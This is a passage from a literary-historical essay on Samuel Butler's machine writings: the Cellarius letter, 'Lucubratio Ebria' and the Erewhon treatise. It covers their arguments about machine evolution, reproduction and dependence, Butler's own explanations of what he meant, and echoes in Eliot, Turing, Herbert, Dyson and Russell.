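The treatise also tries to show that people have no more will than engines. It argues that a train driver can stop whenever he pleases, but pleases to stop only where others have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys because his masters give him food and warmth, just as the engine is given them. If this is right, the driver has no will, but neither does the engine, so it has none to impose. People also supply the food and warmth. The writer asks about "those who drive the driver", but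 Butler's narrator leaves out the discussion as too obscure.

Calling a machine a limb does not guarantee that it will work for its owner's good, since a tumour is part of the body and can still kill it. Atmore therefore goes too far in thinking that the writer who calls machines limbs exposed a confusion in the whole treatise. Atmore's reason is that machines cannot invade human territory if they make up that territory.

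The limb view of 1865 would be wrong on this point if a machine kept pursuing an end that no person wanted after its owners had noticed and tried to correct it. A jammed governor would not count, because a broken part is not pursuing anything. The limb view holds if somebody's wishes, even a competitor's, always explain what machines do.

### Who does the selecting

In "The Mechanical Creation" Butler kept the idea from 1863 that humans do the selecting, and added examples of machines competing. He said that two rival models of gun had come to "a stand up fight", while steam engines competed through champion specimens, and when a champion lost, its whole type lost with it. The editor noted in a footnote that steam engines had indeed raced, and that the *Rocket* had won £500.

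In *Erewhon* the machines "have got man to do their struggling for them", and selection now works in both directions. People who back the wrong machines lose out to people who back the right ones, so the progress of machines helps determine which people prosper. Cellarius needed this step but never argued for it.

The limb writer expects machines to change the human race in a different way. In the last chapter, also called *The Machines*, he fears they will make people's powers so equal, and competition so mild, that those of "inferior physique" will escape detection and pass on their weakness. The body might eventually become "purely rudimentary", like the knob on Butler's tobacco pipe, and man "nothing but soul and mechanism", intelligent and without passions. Cellarius had admired the machines for having no passions, so the limb writer's distant future looks similar to the one he is arguing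 against.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* conflates the limb writer's fear that machines will make life easier for the weak with the treatise's warning that machines prey on people. In the novel, opponents hold these two views, which conflict because the treatise predicts that machines will make life harder for anyone who lags behind. The limb writer's fear also fits poorly with his own theory, according to which a short-sighted man who buys spectacles has gained an organ.

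Evidence about survival and births could decide between the two views. The test is whether people who adopt a new machine leave more descendants than those who refuse it, and whether weaker people then leave more than they used to. Adopters' wealth alone would not show this, because the rich often have fewer children. It also matters whether a family or a country can refuse a machine and carry on. If so, people are selecting the machines, but if refusal regularly ruins them, they have no real choice.

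### Whether machines can reproduce without people

The 1863 letter treated machine reproduction mostly as a joke about courting steam engines, but Butler develops it into a proper argument in the treatise in *Erewhon*. He points out that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the humble bee to reproduce. The bee is part of that system, and people may likewise be part of the machines'. Butler also argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though no thimble ever made a thimble, since a butterfly does not lay a butterfly and most ants and bees never breed at all. He describes a complicated machine as "a city or society" rather than a single thing. Specialised machines breed each part and others assemble them, so the machine has many parents instead of two.

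The best new argument in *Erewhon* is that an entire industry, with its mines, foundries and lathes, already produces the next generation of steam engines, so there is no point in looking for an engine that copies itself. But the industry also includes people. The writer compares machines to clover that depends on one kind of bee, and such clover dies out if the bee does. By that comparison, machines have a reproductive system, but they cannot yet use it without people. The writer who sees machines as human limbs does not answer this argument in the passages that Butler gives him.

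Artificial intelligence now helps develop its successors. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the American company's estimate for its own AI model in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In Butler's terms, the machines are taking over some of the bee's work, though people still supervise it and these figures do not cover making the chips or supplying the power.

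Settling the question would require removing people from every stage of making machines, from deciding what to build to digging the ore, and seeing whether new machines still appeared. If they did, the limb view would be wrong. If even one necessary stage still needs people, they keep control over the rest, provided they know which stage it is and can agree to withhold their labour.

### Whether dependence amounts to rule

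The treatise says that steam has allowed the population to grow so much that suddenly losing steam would be like doubling the number of mouths without adding any food. It also lists people who already serve machines, including the stoker, who cooks for his engine, and the colliers, coal merchants and crews of coal ships who supply him. The writer suspects that more men now tend machines than tend other men.

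The limb view's answer is that everyone depends on his heart and must eat to keep it going, but nobody calls himself its slave. This works well for a man's own heart or spade, but less well for the stoker, who does not own the engine. By the reasoning of the 1865 essay, he is feeding somebody else's limb, and the person who rules him is the thousand-horse man who owns it. Butler never draws this conclusion, though it describes the stoker of 1865 better than the treatise does, since a stoker who walked off the job would have to answer to his employer.

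A machine rules the people who depend on it when they can no longer stop it without unbearable harm and can no longer change what it does while it runs. People can test the first condition by switching the machine off for a time, and the second by giving it new instructions that conflict with what it is doing. The Erewhonians, persuaded by the treatise, took the far more drastic step of destroying every invention of the previous 271 years. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country, but the people survived, and no machine had resisted them.

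## Joke, satire or warning: how the essays have been read

Readers have taken the Cellarius letter as a joke, as an attack on Darwin and as a serious warning. Butler explained what he had meant by his machines at least four times, starting almost nine years after the letter: in a letter to Darwin in May 1872, in a preface the following month, in *Unconscious Memory* (1880) and in a last preface in 1901. He said the idea began as a joke, flatly denied that he was attacking Darwin, and never claimed that he meant it as a serious warning.

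### What Butler told Darwin

*Erewhon* came out anonymously at the end of March 1872, and some reviewers thought its chapters on machines mocked the *Origin*. Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to correct this reading. He called the theory that machines will supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning".

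Butler claimed that in *Erewhon* he wanted to show "how easy it is to be plausible", and how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. He named his target as "Butler's analogy", which the editors of Darwin's correspondence identify as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Bishop Joseph Butler. The bishop argued that God's government as the Bible describes it resembles the order of nature, and that God is the author of both. He reasoned, for example, that since a worm survives the change into a fly, people may well survive death. On this account, the treatise in *Erewhon* is a parody that piles up likenesses between machines and animals until the reader accepts a conclusion that no likeness can prove. Butler gave this explanation to Darwin, who had put a quotation from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*.

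Butler gave Darwin three reasons for hiding the target: the book already contained as much heresy as it would bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and people think harder about a puzzle. He compared the puzzle to "Who is Griffiths?", a question that a safe-maker had painted on walls as an advertisement in the 1860s.

This is the best evidence for reading the idea as a joke, because it is Butler's earliest statement and he had no obvious need to make up the claim that his target was a bishop. But he was writing to a man he revered and feared he had insulted, and dismissing the idea as nonsense was the simplest course. In the same letter he called himself "utterly incapable" of forming a scientific opinion worth considering, yet five years later he published the first of his four books on evolution. The parody of the bishop also belongs only to the novel. By Butler's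 account he had the idea first and found a target for it afterwards, so the letter gives no reason to think that Cellarius had the *Analogy* in mind in 1863.

In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler told the public much the same. He said few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin, and he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book they were aimed at, and he still declined to name it.

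### The clockwork mouse

Eight years later, in *Unconscious Memory*, Butler gave a quite different account. Darwin had traced life back to a few simple forms, and Butler wondered where those had come from. He asked whether life might be only very intricate mechanism. A kitten pounces on the tag of a shoelace because it takes any movement it cannot explain for life. A grown cat knows better, but will spring at a clockwork mouse. Butler thought people might be fooled too if the toy could also stop and start by itself, pretend to eat and wash its face. He then imagined a machine that responded suitably to every emergency of life. He reasoned that we would have to call it alive, and that perhaps being alive is no more than that, in which case a man is a toy mouse that runs for seventy years. Machines could then come to life simply by growing complicated enough, and Butler wrote that "we were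 certainly doing our best to make them so".

This is a serious argument, and a much better one than Cellarius's remark about "feeding" an engine, but it is doubtful evidence of Butler's views in 1863. None of it appears in the letter, and Butler admitted that he could not remember his exact position. By 1880 he had also quarrelled with Darwin and was defending an evolutionary theory of his own, so it suited him to trace that theory to his earliest work.

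Butler acknowledged the humour in "Darwin among the Machines", writing that there was "plenty of amusement to be got out of this line" but that he knew he would have to leave it sooner or later. He thought the essay "certainly not good" and "Lucubratio Ebria" "a good deal worse", though he "believed more" in the views of the second. While writing *Erewhon*, he still considered it best to look at machines as limbs. He gave that view only a couple of pages because he had lost his copy of the essay and because "there was more amusement in the other view". The length of the anti-machine treatise therefore does not show which view he held.

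Evidence from 1865 supports him on the second essay. Butler evidently wanted someone to judge "Lucubratio Ebria". He was sure that FitzGerald, the founder of The Press, would print it, so he sent it instead to a friend he believed to be "the sterner critic", and half expected that friend to turn it down.

Butler also kept using the idea that machines are limbs. If they are, he reasoned, then limbs may be machines that living things have made for themselves. He explained how they could have done so without knowing it by habit, carried over from ancestors who were in some sense the same person as their descendants. He worked this theory out in *Life and Habit* (1877), and in the preface of 1901 he still believed it "to be quite sound". He said nothing there about the Cellarius letter except where he wrote it, when it appeared and how he enlarged it.

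### Whether Butler was attacking Darwin

Writing as Cellarius, Butler applies Darwin's ideas of a single ancestor, rudimentary organs and selection to machines, and ends up imagining steam engines courting. A reader may well suspect reasoning that leads to such a conclusion, and the Dictionary of NZ Biography's *Samuel Butler* describes the articles Butler later used in *Erewhon* as satire on Darwin's theory. He eventually attacked natural selection in print, at length and with some bitterness.

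But Butler's hostility to Darwin came later. In 1863 he was defending Darwin in the same newspaper, and he did not read the older evolutionists until 1877 and 1878, when he took up their cause against Darwin. The strongest evidence is in *Unconscious Memory* (1880). By then Butler would have had reason to boast of an early attack on Darwin, but he described his younger self as "one of Mr. Darwin's many enthusiastic admirers".

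Darwin seems to have taken no offence. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines*, an entry on a Dickinson College history website, cites George Dyson's 1997 book and adds that "Darwin was offended", but the letters of 1872 suggest otherwise. Darwin answered Butler's apology in a letter, now lost, that told him he had sent for *Erewhon*. Butler then visited Darwin's house on 19 May, and on 30 May he wrote to thank him for a "kind letter" and for a visit he would always remember with pleasure. Darwin had just paid two guineas to a young friend of Butler's for drawings of dogs, which he used in *The Expression of the Emotions*. In April 1873 Darwin wrote again, warmly, about Butler's next book. The lost reply may have contained some reproach, but Darwin probably would not have invited Butler to stay on such friendly terms if he had been offended.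 He may never have read the Cellarius letter, since the printed copy among his papers shows only that it reached him.

The real quarrel began at the end of the decade and concerned a biography of Erasmus Darwin, not machines.

### Whether he was warning anyone

Cellarius promises at the start to make his readers "think seriously of the future prospects of the human race". Butler returned to the argument in 1865 and again in *Erewhon*, making it stronger each time, and his persistence over nine years suggests that he meant it as more than a joke. The American critic Lewis Mumford discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970) and thought that readers should take only the call to destroy the machines with a grain of salt. This distinction is sensible, since the claim that people are growing dependent on machines can be true whether or not the machines should be destroyed.

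It is less convincing as an account of what Butler intended. In 1872 he had good reason to play down any serious meaning. By 1901 he no longer had that reason and could easily have claimed to be a prophet, but he did not. He had dropped the call for war as early as 1865. He was also good at defending, with a straight face, things he did not believe. *The Fair Haven* (1873), his sham defence of the Christian miracles, fooled two church newspapers. According to a letter reprinted with Jones (1912), *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, Darwin told Butler that he would never have suspected the author of being unorthodox if he had not known who wrote it.

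Butler probably wrote the 1863 letter for fun and without any fear of machines, but the question really interested him, and treating it playfully does not make it idle. E. M. Forster, who admired Butler and learned from him, called him "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual and the impossible "until the reader isn't sure which is which". Butler disliked the suggestion that his satire had no point. In 1902 a critic in *The Spectator* endorsed an old remark that anyone who accepted the teaching of *Erewhon* would end up morally and intellectually "nowhere", and said this was Butler's aim. Butler, four months from his death, protested that this was "a very disgraceful imputation".

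### Silence in Christchurch, success in London

Nobody is known to have answered either essay in The Press, although the 1862 dialogue had started a quarrel that lasted for months. Perhaps readers took the Cellarius letter as a joke and saw nothing to dispute, or perhaps they were tired of Darwin, as A.M. feared.

*Erewhon* did far better. Butler credited its success mainly to favourable reviews in the Pall Mall Gazette of 12 April 1872 and The Spectator of 20 April, and recalled that the first edition sold out in about three weeks. The book's anonymity also helped, because many readers took it for a sequel to *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by the popular writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Butler insisted that he had finished all but about the last twenty pages before he saw Bulwer-Lytton's book advertised. The Athenaeum named Butler as the author on 25 May, and sales then fell by 90 percent,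 according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*.

### George Eliot's unconscious machines

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, whose second-to-last chapter, "Shadows of the Coming Race", imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the least skilled out of work first and eventually the cleverest, while human bodies become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. His friend Eliza Savage may have given him the idea in September 1879.

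The resemblance is close, but it does not prove plagiarism. Eliot had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. Her title openly refers to Bulwer-Lytton's novel, and she may have meant her readers to recognise *Erewhon* too. When another character asks where these notions come from, the narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs".

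Eliot also changed the argument about consciousness. The treatise in *Erewhon* argues that machines may become conscious, but her version requires only that they do the work better than people. Her narrator expects machines to replace people because they lack consciousness, which he suggests may be an "idle parasite" that slows people down. He says the planet could end up full of "mute orations" and "mute rhapsodies", with nobody there "even to enjoy the silence".

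### The essay that went missing

The British Museum had a copy of the Cellarius letter, but Butler never recovered "Lucubratio Ebria". For more than forty years, anyone without access to old files of The Press could learn of his view of machines as limbs only from a few pages of *Erewhon* and his brief recollections.

The Press reprinted the essay on 25 May 1911, the newspaper's fiftieth anniversary. In spring 1912 Henry Festing Jones, Butler's friend and biographer, paid 27 shillings and sixpence for the letter in which Darwin had recommended the 1862 dialogue. On 1 June The Press published his request for readers' help in finding the dialogue, and a week later it reprinted the dialogue. Jones included both machine essays in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* that year, and Streatfeild reprinted them in 1914.

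Even then the first essay remained much better known than the second. When The Press reprinted the Cellarius letter on 5 December 1935, it called the letter the most notable of Butler's contributions and did not mention that he had contradicted it. The digitised text of that reprint is badly damaged. Cellarius wrote that people would find it impossible to refrain from asking where the progress of machines will end, but the digitised text reads "We shall refrain from asking". The passage in which he says that people are creating their own successors is missing, so his question about who will succeed man goes unanswered.

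In 1960 a reader wrote to The Press to ask for the date of the second article, which Butler could not remember. In a reply printed below Primrose (1960), *Butler and Mesopotamia*, the editor pointed to a letter of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent", which the scholar Joseph Jones thought Butler had probably written. The second article was actually "Lucubratio Ebria", published on 29 July 1865, which the paper had reprinted in 1911.

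The letter and the novel are also easy to confuse. Osborne treats the letter as a chapter that Butler put into *Erewhon*, and misquotes it as "gaining ground on us every day", where Cellarius wrote "Day by day, however, the machines are gaining ground upon us". The misquotation is harmless, but confusing the two texts can seriously mislead readers. Both use the example of the watch that will outlive the clock, in almost the same words, but in *Erewhon* Butler soon adds "I fear none of the existing machines". Cellarius could not have written that, since he wanted every existing machine destroyed at once.

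### Writers on machine intelligence

*Erewhon* has been in print continuously since 1872, according to Robinson's *Samuel Butler, 1835–1902*, so most later writers met Butler's machines there. Some of their stories could be mistaken for his. Taylor and Dorin describe Laurence Manning's *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), in which robots from another world laugh at people for thinking themselves the masters, and one remarks, "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

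The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly, and said that people would have to expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*. No machine takes control in the novel, although a treatise within it predicts that machines will. Turing did not draw on the novel's rival philosopher, who describes machines as limbs.

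Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set long after the "Butlerian Jihad", a crusade against computers and thinking machines, and opponents of AI have since adopted the phrase as a slogan. Many readers assume that Herbert named the crusade after Samuel Butler. It closely resembles the history of Erewhon, a country that fought over its machines and banned them, whereas Cellarius only proposes a war. *Dune* does not explain the name, and later books by other writers derive it from a fictional woman called Butler. Herbert may well have intended the allusion, but the resemblance is the main evidence for it.

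George Dyson, a historian of technology, brought new attention to the 1863 letter when he used its title for his book *Darwin among the Machines* (1997). *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), a review in Times Higher Education, described the book as built around the "unresolved" debate between Darwin and Butler. That label is misleading for 1863, when the two men were on the same side. The blog Rough Type reposted the letter because of new predictions about servitude to intelligent machines. Its writer had known the letter for years through Dyson's quotations before finding the full text online. He misdated it to 1865, the year Butler rejected it. The Marginalian (2022) introduced the letter after a complaint about the algorithms that choose what people read and hear, and presented Butler as a prophet "a century and a half ahead of his time".

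In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the treatise in *Erewhon* at length as an early statement of the fear that people will lose control of their machines. He also gives the reply that machines are only limbs outside the body, and judges that Butler was undecided. His evidence comes from the novel, where an unnamed Erewhonian makes the reply. Taylor and Dorin, who complain that debates about AI seldom look back beyond the 1940s, are unusual in mentioning that Butler had made the same reply himself, in the newspaper that printed the first essay.
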